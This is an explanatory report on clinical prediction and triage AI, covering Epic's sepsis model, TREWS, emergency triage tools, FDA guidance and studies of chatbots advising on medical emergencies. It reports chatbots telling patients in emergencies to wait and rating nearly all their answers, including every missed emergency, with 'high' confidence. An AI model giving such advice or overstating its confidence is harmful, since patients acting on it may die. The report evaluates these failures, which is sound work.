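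*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Many of the sepsis patients it flagged were already getting treatment, and it identified just 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

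Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed them for it, although billing practices vary. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic trained the model to predict what clinicians already suspected, and even included antibiotics among its inputs.

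Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, a prediction model's risk score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 p.m. In old records, this looks like a correct prediction almost three hours ahead, but the doctor learned nothing from it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites an evaluation that measured this effect in a model that identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% of the time with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

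Epic disputed the Michigan findings, objecting that the researchers had set a low threshold, which leads to more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more cases than the 67% it already missed. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it covers every possible threshold. The Prisma study measured deaths, which matter more than accuracy, but an association doesn't prove that the model prevented any.

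Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found that the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments in Texas.

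### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It is designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection and organ failure. Each hospital can tune the model on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version of the model triggered the alerts, and the old one ran in the background for comparison. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows its results when the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they tested.

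| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test | All sepsis cases flagged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

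The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score that early because it is unreliable. The last column counts these patients as missed, as a hospital would. At Michigan, counting them lowers the share of sepsis cases the model flagged in advance from 60% to about 42%.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than a flagged patient in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Hospitals also can't simply copy each other's cutoffs, since the cutoff score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

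Even this study may overstate the model's accuracy. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out cases that nobody recognised. An alert may also have prompted a clinician to order them, which would make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the sepsis rate didn't change after the new version arrived, so this effect is probably small. They did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

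### Why most alarms are false

A tool can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because critical illness is rare. Calculating how many alarms are false requires the tool's *sensitivity*, the share of critically ill patients it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of other patients it does not flag.

Suppose 10,000 people visit an emergency department and 200 of them are critically ill. A tool with 80% sensitivity flags 160 of the 200. If its specificity is also 80%, it wrongly flags 20% of the other 9,800, which is 1,960 people. Only 160 of its 2,120 alarms, or 7.5%, are right. In general,

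share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of patients who are critically ill. The table compares this tool with a more cautious one, and with the same tool in a unit where critical illness is five times as common.

| Critically ill patients in 10,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
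|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 80% | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| 200 | 60% | 95% | 120 | 490 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 800 | 1,800 | 30.8% |

An alarm that is right 7.5% of the time can still be useful, because the probability of critical illness is only 2% among all patients and 0.5% among those with no alarm. Its value depends on what staff do in response. If a nurse takes two minutes to check each flagged patient, finding one critically ill patient takes about 27 minutes of nursing time, which may be worthwhile. If staff instead start strong antibiotics for every flagged patient, 1,960 people get drugs they don't need.

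Recent triage tools are about as accurate as the one in this example. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies and combined the results of four that predicted critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments, which gave an AUC of 0.874. If the scores of patients with and without these outcomes follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 79% each.

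The four studies' results differed far more than chance would explain. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the AUC in a new setting would fall, runs from 0.803 to 0.922. About 5% to 10% of alarms would be correct if 2% of patients were critically ill, under the same assumption about bell curves.

In the studies that compared AI with conventional triage directly, the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Ashour and El-Banna projected that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients than conventional triage and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more people. These projections depend on the assumed threshold and illness rate. The review concludes that a high AUC does not establish that a tool beats conventional triage at the thresholds hospitals would use, or that patients benefit. Many of the studies lacked external validation or didn't properly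 report calibration.

### Whether patients do better

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care. Only three of the studies measured what happened after hospitals began using the alerts.

One of the three evaluated TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how it performed over two years at five hospitals. It raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits, about one for every 15 visits, and flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded evaluations of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

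These figures look much better than the first Epic model's, but the two sets are not directly comparable. For TREWS, an alert counted as right when a clinician confirmed it, whereas the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to the records. In at least one hospital, TREWS also sent alerts only after a sign of organ failure, which makes false alarms less likely but gives less warning.

The study of patient outcomes covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. After adjustment for how ill the patients were on arrival, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). That group also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

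The TREWS result is stronger evidence than an AUC because it concerns patient outcomes. But the study was not randomised and had no comparison group treated without TREWS. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when sepsis is easy to recognise or when the ward is well staffed, and those patients might have done better anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that sepsis patients are equally ill on all shifts, but 15% die on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones, whatever the software does. Clinicians confirm 80% of alerts promptly on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. With 100 patients on each kind of shift, 20 of the 120 patients with prompt confirmation die (16.7%), compared with 15 of the other 80 (18.8%). Prompt confirmation appears to lower mortality by about two percentage points, although it had no effect. Adjusting for severity would not remove this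 difference, because severity is the same in both groups.

The comparison also left out people without sepsis, so it couldn't show whether false alarms led to harmful treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's model. That is plausible, but the systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received from hospitals.

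Random assignment deals with these problems. Another of the three studies, a single-centre trial in Thailand, randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care, so the alert probably sped up treatment. Faster antibiotics should help people with sepsis, but treatment speed doesn't measure whether they recovered.

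### A triage tool in three emergency departments

Triage nurses decide how urgently each new patient needs care, usually on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In a 2025 paper in NEJM AI, R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues at Yale and Johns Hopkins studied what happened when nurses at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States began using an AI tool for this.

The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and mode of arrival to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It converts these probabilities into a recommended triage level within seconds. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) that it also displays short, plain-language reasons, which software derives from Shapley values,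 the method some lenders use to explain credit scores. Nurses record whether they agree and choose the level themselves.

The researchers compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after, for a total of 174,648 visits.

| Urgency level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High (1 or 2) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Middle (3) | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
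| Low (4 or 5) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

Nurses also seem to have become better at telling which patients were seriously ill. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that, with the tool, they gave a high urgency level to a larger share of the patients who went on to need critical care. The number of high ratings hardly changed, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from simply rating more people as urgent.

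Patients also moved through the departments faster. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of this to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The largest change was for critically ill patients, who reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Patients moved faster partly because many more of them now qualified for the separate fast track for low-urgency cases.

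A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. The two 180-day periods fall in different seasons, and the departments adopted the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when hospitals were still recovering from the Covid pandemic. Because they adopted it at different times, a single event is less likely to explain the whole change, but a general trend still could. The tool's main effect was to lower urgency ratings, but the study didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether the people moved to low urgency came to harm later.

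The researchers also had a financial interest in the result. Jeremiah Hinson, one of the study's authors, is entitled to royalties from the technology and works for a subsidiary of Danaher, the parent company of Radiometer, which sells it.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm or to overlook an ill patient because no alarm appeared. In the earlier example, the tool doesn't flag 40 of the 200 critically ill patients. A nurse who is reassured by the lack of an alarm may miss some of those 40 patients they would otherwise have caught.

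A randomised experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 measured automation bias among 457 American hospital clinicians, using written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised this accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. The dermatologists described earlier were similarly vulnerable to wrong advice.

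*Alert fatigue* is the opposite problem. Staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms, including the correct ones. At one large health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, though heavy workloads probably contributed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Its first Covid patient had arrived less than a month earlier. The model's accuracy may have fallen because the patients had changed, but the paper notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overwhelmed.

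Because of alert fatigue, a less sensitive tool can help more patients. Suppose staff can't tell which alarms are right, and respond to 13% of those from the tool with 80% sensitivity. They would reach only about 21 of the 160 ill patients it flags. The less sensitive tool flags just 120, but if staff respond to 60% of its alarms, they reach 72. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an early emergency department alert whose developers made this trade-off. A previous attempt had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped paying attention, so the developers chose a higher threshold and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, just below their target of 80%.

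Hospitals need to test clinicians and the tool together, because the tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well they will do. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, nurses who usually agreed with the tool were generally more accurate than the tool alone, and those who often disagreed were less accurate than it. Following the tool may have helped, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the nurses who agreed more may simply have been better at triage, and so better at judging when the tool was right.

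Adding a person's prediction to a model's doesn't always improve accuracy. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a two-month test at seven New York hospitals, in which a model and more than 500 nurses predicted which of nearly 50,000 patients would need admission. Combining the two sets of predictions was not significantly more accurate than using the model's alone. Predicting admissions is only a small part of a triage nurse's job, though. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (2026), based on observation at three Danish emergency departments, found that triage is a changing and negotiated process, which accuracy tests measure only in part.

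### How the FDA regulates these tools

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The guidance isn't binding and replaces a 2022 version.

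According to National Law Review, software is likely to avoid regulation as a device if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. Software is likely to count as a device if it interprets medical images or signals, gives time-critical instructions, or does not show its reasoning.

The new guidance is more lenient in some respects. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions the law didn't require. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if it meets the other conditions. Cooley's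 *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that this also applies to some risk scores, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information.

Most emergency tools will not benefit from the FDA's relaxed oversight of decision support software. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software which predicts a time-critical event remains under FDA oversight even if it gives only one recommendation. Sepsis alerts clearly fit that description, and triage tools that predict critical illness probably do too. Keeping these tools under oversight makes sense given the evidence on automation bias, because a clinician with only seconds to respond can't properly check the reasoning behind an alert.

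For less urgent software, the exclusion relies heavily on clinicians catching mistakes by reviewing the software's reasoning. The JAMA experiment suggests that they often can't, at least when the explanation is a highlighted X-ray. A hospital that buys unregulated software therefore has to test its accuracy itself. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly skip that test, even for sepsis models.

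## Language models that advise on medical emergencies

Hospital prediction tools mostly give trained staff a score, but a chatbot gives written advice, often to someone alone at home, and no clinician checks it before that person acts. Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health advice. Some of them need to know whether to go to hospital at once, and they could die if the answer is wrong.

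### The ChatGPT Health evaluation

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its advice on how urgently people need care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 patient scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of these 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. That produced 960 answers. The prompt asked for an explanation, a confidence rating and one of four levels:

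- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: get a medical appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get a medical appointment in the next 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the reference standard by independently choosing a level for each vignette, using published guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Half of the vignettes had one right level, and the rest were edge cases in which two neighbouring levels were reasonable.

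In cases with one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of semi-urgent and 77% of urgent cases, but in only 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its mistakes on non-urgent cases were milder, since it mostly suggested a routine appointment. It never sent these patients to an emergency department, although Medical Brief and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) both report that it told 64.8% of them to seek immediate care.

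The explanations for the missed emergencies read well. For a patient having a severe asthma attack, the system identified the buildup of carbon dioxide in the blood as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but advised waiting because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Both observations were accurate, so a reader without medical training would have had little reason to object.

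In edge cases, a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of answers that moved to a different level from 3.3% to 13.3%, though 30 of the 32 changed answers stayed within the acceptable range. In a statistical model, such a comment multiplied the odds of a shift in either direction by nearly 12. Medical Brief misreports this as making the system nearly 12 times more likely to play down symptoms. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data are consistent with a gap of up to 14 percentage points between Black and white patients.

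The strangest result involved a banner linking to a suicide helpline, which appeared in all 16 answers for a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts with a specific method in mind. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same account, the banner appeared in none. A user could not have predicted this, and an average score across cases would not have revealed it.

### What the 52% figure measures

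According to Medical Brief, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study does not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

Another problem with the headline figure, which the reply did not mention, is that the 64 emergency answers come from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies separately.

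| Emergency | Answers | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The system under-triaged in 17% of all 192 answers. Running one vignette many times measures how consistently a system fails on it, but provides little evidence about other emergencies. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss, because that share depends on how many resemble the asthma case. The asthma result is still alarming, since asthma attacks are common and the system got this one wrong nearly every time.

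OpenAI's objection about normal use has some merit, because the prompt forced the system to pick one letter. In an ordinary conversation, it might have told the patient to see a doctor tomorrow but to go to hospital at once if breathing got harder. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether free conversation makes the advice safer. They gave 12 models 527 cases, each with one clear answer, first asking for a level from A to D and then letting the models reply freely. Another model judged which level each free reply conveyed.

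All 12 models under-triaged more often in conversation than when they had to choose a letter. GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time of the Mount Sinai test, rated 16.5% of cases too low when choosing a letter and 28.6% in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 7.1% and 25.6% of cases too low, respectively. Over-triage fell for every model, so the conversational answers generally recommended less urgent care. Part of the change may arise because hedged prose is hard to classify by urgency, since two people who labelled a sample of the replies agreed only 73% of the time. But the result doesn't support the idea that a forced choice made ChatGPT Health look worse than it is.

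### Missing knowledge or a misplaced threshold

A system can miss an emergency because it doesn't detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but its threshold for recommending hospital is too high. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) that the second problem explains much of why systems missed emergencies.

Their argument uses standard decision theory. Suppose p is the probability that a patient needs emergency care, M is the cost of missing an emergency, and U is the cost of an unnecessary hospital visit. Staying at home has an expected cost of p × M, and going to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × U. Going is better when

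p > U / (U + M)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the patient should seek emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A model that estimates the risk at 30% and advises waiting may have judged the patient's condition well but still given bad advice.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University reran the Mount Sinai vignettes. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another. The probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

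This is good evidence that a plain instruction can make the advice safer, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The main analysis uses the same four emergency vignettes, so the high AUCs may not hold for other emergencies. They were 0.88 to 0.94 on a wider set that counted borderline cases as emergencies. The threshold explains only part of the failure, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. OpenAI has not disclosed the product's instructions and safeguards, and the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, so outsiders can't find out why.

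Yamin and colleagues also found that models' default thresholds varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. A patient who reads "this can probably wait until tomorrow" cannot tell how much risk the model's threshold allows.

Later tests found fewer missed emergencies. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) used the Mount Sinai vignettes to test OpenEvidence, a system for physicians that looks up medical sources before answering. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer chatbots on questions about breathing and lung problems.

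| Cases | System | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai vignettes | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% |
| Mount Sinai vignettes | OpenEvidence | 12.5% |
| Mount Sinai vignettes | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | 0% to 6% |
| Psychiatric emergencies | 15 chatbots, combined | 5.5% |
| High-risk respiratory cases | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| High-risk respiratory cases | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
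| High-risk respiratory cases | Grok 4.1 | 22% |

Comparing rows with different cases doesn't show which system is better, and each respiratory figure comes from only 50 answers. Within the Mount Sinai vignettes, the newer models clearly did better but raised more false alarms, sending 12% to 28% of the non-emergency cases to an emergency department, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. In the psychiatric test, 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too cautious. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have no emergency, so even a 12% rate of false alarms would send many of them to hospital unnecessarily.

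Asking the chatbots how sure they were did not help identify the emergencies they missed. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected a confidence rating with each answer, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

In all these tests the model received a complete and orderly account. Real patients have to decide what to mention, often without knowing which details matter. A randomised trial at Oxford by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), measured how much this worsens results.

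Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes how the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom detailed medical scenarios, ten in all, and asked them to work out the likely condition and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or their usual source, typically a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots.

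| | Right condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the chatbots | 34% | 44% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. Participants often left out facts that the chatbot needed for a diagnosis, and small changes in wording or emphasis could lead to very different advice. Most of the mistakes about the condition arose in the conversation, since the chatbots made few when they had all the facts. But most of the mistakes about what to do would have remained even if no information had been lost, because the chatbots alone were wrong about this 44% of the time.

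The trial has limits. Participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is actually ill might describe the symptoms more fully, or be too frightened or confused to do so. The chatbots tested are also older than those on sale now.

A chatbot could recover some of the missing facts by asking for them, as a doctor does, but models have been weak at this. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested models on records of real emergency visits for chest pain. The models had to choose what evidence to gather before giving a diagnosis. Their diagnoses were much better when they were given the evidence, but most models achieved only two fifths to four fifths of that improvement when they had to decide what to order. Every model missed at least a quarter of the time-critical cases, and the models with the best average scores were not always the safest.

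People may not notice when medical advice is poor. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people without medical training read answers to health questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and the rest from GPT-3, a much older model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. Readers also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiments on non-medical questions, but acting on a wrong medical answer could harm them.

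Experts, too, can give high marks to a tool that makes serious errors. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had two critical care clinicians rate a language model's triage advice for 40 cases on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave it 5.98 for clarity, 5.94 for the trust it would inspire in users and 5.35 for the appropriateness of its recommendations. The researchers then ran the same tool on 10,030 emergency department records, and its urgency levels matched the reference levels 57% of the time. It gave too low an urgency level to 67% of the patients in the most urgent category, who need life-saving treatment immediately.

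The tool placed nearly all of those patients just one category lower, which is still urgent, so it would not have sent them home. Also, only five of the 40 rated cases were from the top category. Even so, a hospital that relied on the ratings would have learned very little about the tool's main weakness.

The fair comparison for these models is human triage, which often assigns the wrong level of urgency. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments. Staff assigned too low a level in 3.3% of visits and too high a level in 28.9%. About a third of patients who turned out to need a life-saving intervention had not been in the most urgent category on arrival. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Heerschap and colleagues, because the audit judged each level by what the patient later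 needed.

### One label in a patient's record

A model that is accurate overall can still tend to neglect one kind of patient. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used a counterfactual test to look for such tendencies. Alexander (2026) describes the test in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

The researchers took real emergency records from two hospitals, Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, but only one of whom later got worse, and asked several language models which patient to see first. Given neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who later got worse at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in a total of 221,556 comparisons.

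Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department worsened every model's choices at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it made the model switch to the patient who did not deteriorate. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

A model is arguably entitled to use this information. If frequent visitors are less likely than others to deteriorate, giving them lower priority would be right on average, even though it was wrong for the patients in these pairs. The strongest counterargument is that part of the effect came from tone, which gives a doctor no information about the patient's heart or lungs and so is hard to defend on medical grounds. In another part of the experiment, the researchers expressed the same idea in neutral and stigmatising words. The neutral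 wording, "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions", did less damage in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

An accuracy test would probably have missed the label's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks the right patient in 750 of 1,000 pairs, and that the sicker patient's record contains the label in 50 of those pairs. If the label makes the model switch from the right patient to the wrong one in 9.4% of the 50, it adds about five mistakes and lowers accuracy from 75% to 74.5%. A hospital would take that drop for noise, although all the extra mistakes fall on one group. The counterfactual test finds the problem because it keeps everything else about the patient the same.

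The effects varied widely between models, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. The experiment also compared patients two at a time, whereas a triage nurse has to rank everyone in the waiting room.

### Where models have helped doctors

The best results for language models come from settings where professionals supply the information. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 76 real patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. The model and two experienced physicians diagnosed each patient from the same text in the patient's record at three points: triage, the first examination by a doctor, and admission. Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them.

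At triage, the diagnosis from o1, now an old model, was right or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. The gap was largest at this stage, when the least information was available. The model was right or very close for nine more patients than the better physician, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the model clearly performed at the level of experienced doctors on this task.

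This result is compatible with the Oxford trial. The notes in a hospital record come from nurses and doctors who knew what to ask and what to measure, so much of the information had been gathered before the model was used. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they could not see and question the patient as they normally do. The test measured diagnosis, and the Mount Sinai vignettes show that a model can name the condition correctly and still advise the patient to wait.

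None of this establishes that patients do better when doctors have such a model. One prospective study came closer, but it took place in primary care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to build a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. In 2025 they compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported getting better.

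The Penda tool avoids several of the problems above. A clinician gathers the facts, the model checks for errors, and the clinician decides whether to act on any warning. The study shows that this arrangement can reduce mistakes in routine care. It provides much less evidence about emergencies, where staff have less time to consider a warning. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome.

### Probabilities instead of prose

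Some developers have replaced prose output with probabilities. A *decision model* reads a case and a list of options and outputs a probability for each option. *Osler* (2026) presents two such models for medicine, which do this in a single step without generating text. For triage, the output might be 70% for urgent care and 10% for each of three other options.

A probability is much easier to evaluate than a free-form reply because it needs no interpretation. Linzmayer and colleagues needed a second model to interpret each reply, and even people often disagreed about what a reply recommended. A hospital can check how often claims given a 70% probability turn out to be true, calculate how many missed emergencies and false alarms any threshold would produce, and easily repeat the test whenever the model changes.

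*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on a decision model called Jev and on four general-purpose models prompted to state probabilities. The main comparison used 135 decision points from 62 cases. At each point, the right action was urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care, or asking for more information.

The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the options:

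Brier score = Σ (probability given to the option − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. If the model gives 70% to urgent care and 10% to each of the other three options, it scores 0.12 when urgent care is right and 1.32 when another option is right. Giving every option 25% always scores 0.75.

Jev had the best average score of the five models, at 0.610, but came fourth at choosing the right action. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.226. It recognised 22 of the 26 cases that needed urgent care, but it asked for more information in only 3 of the 37 cases where that was the right action. The best of the other models did so in 10.

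When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it caught 36 of the 37 cases where it didn't, but it also asked for more in over half of the cases where none was needed. Removing the prose therefore didn't fix the weakness that hurt people in the Oxford trial, but it made that weakness easy to count.

### Deciding half the cases and passing on the rest

A useful probability lets a system handle the cases it is likely to get right and leave the others to a clinician. Researchers call this *selective classification*. The hospital first sets a maximum error rate, such as 2%, for the decisions the system makes alone. It then runs the system on past cases with known answers to find a confidence threshold that keeps errors within that rate. From then on, the system decides only the cases above the threshold.

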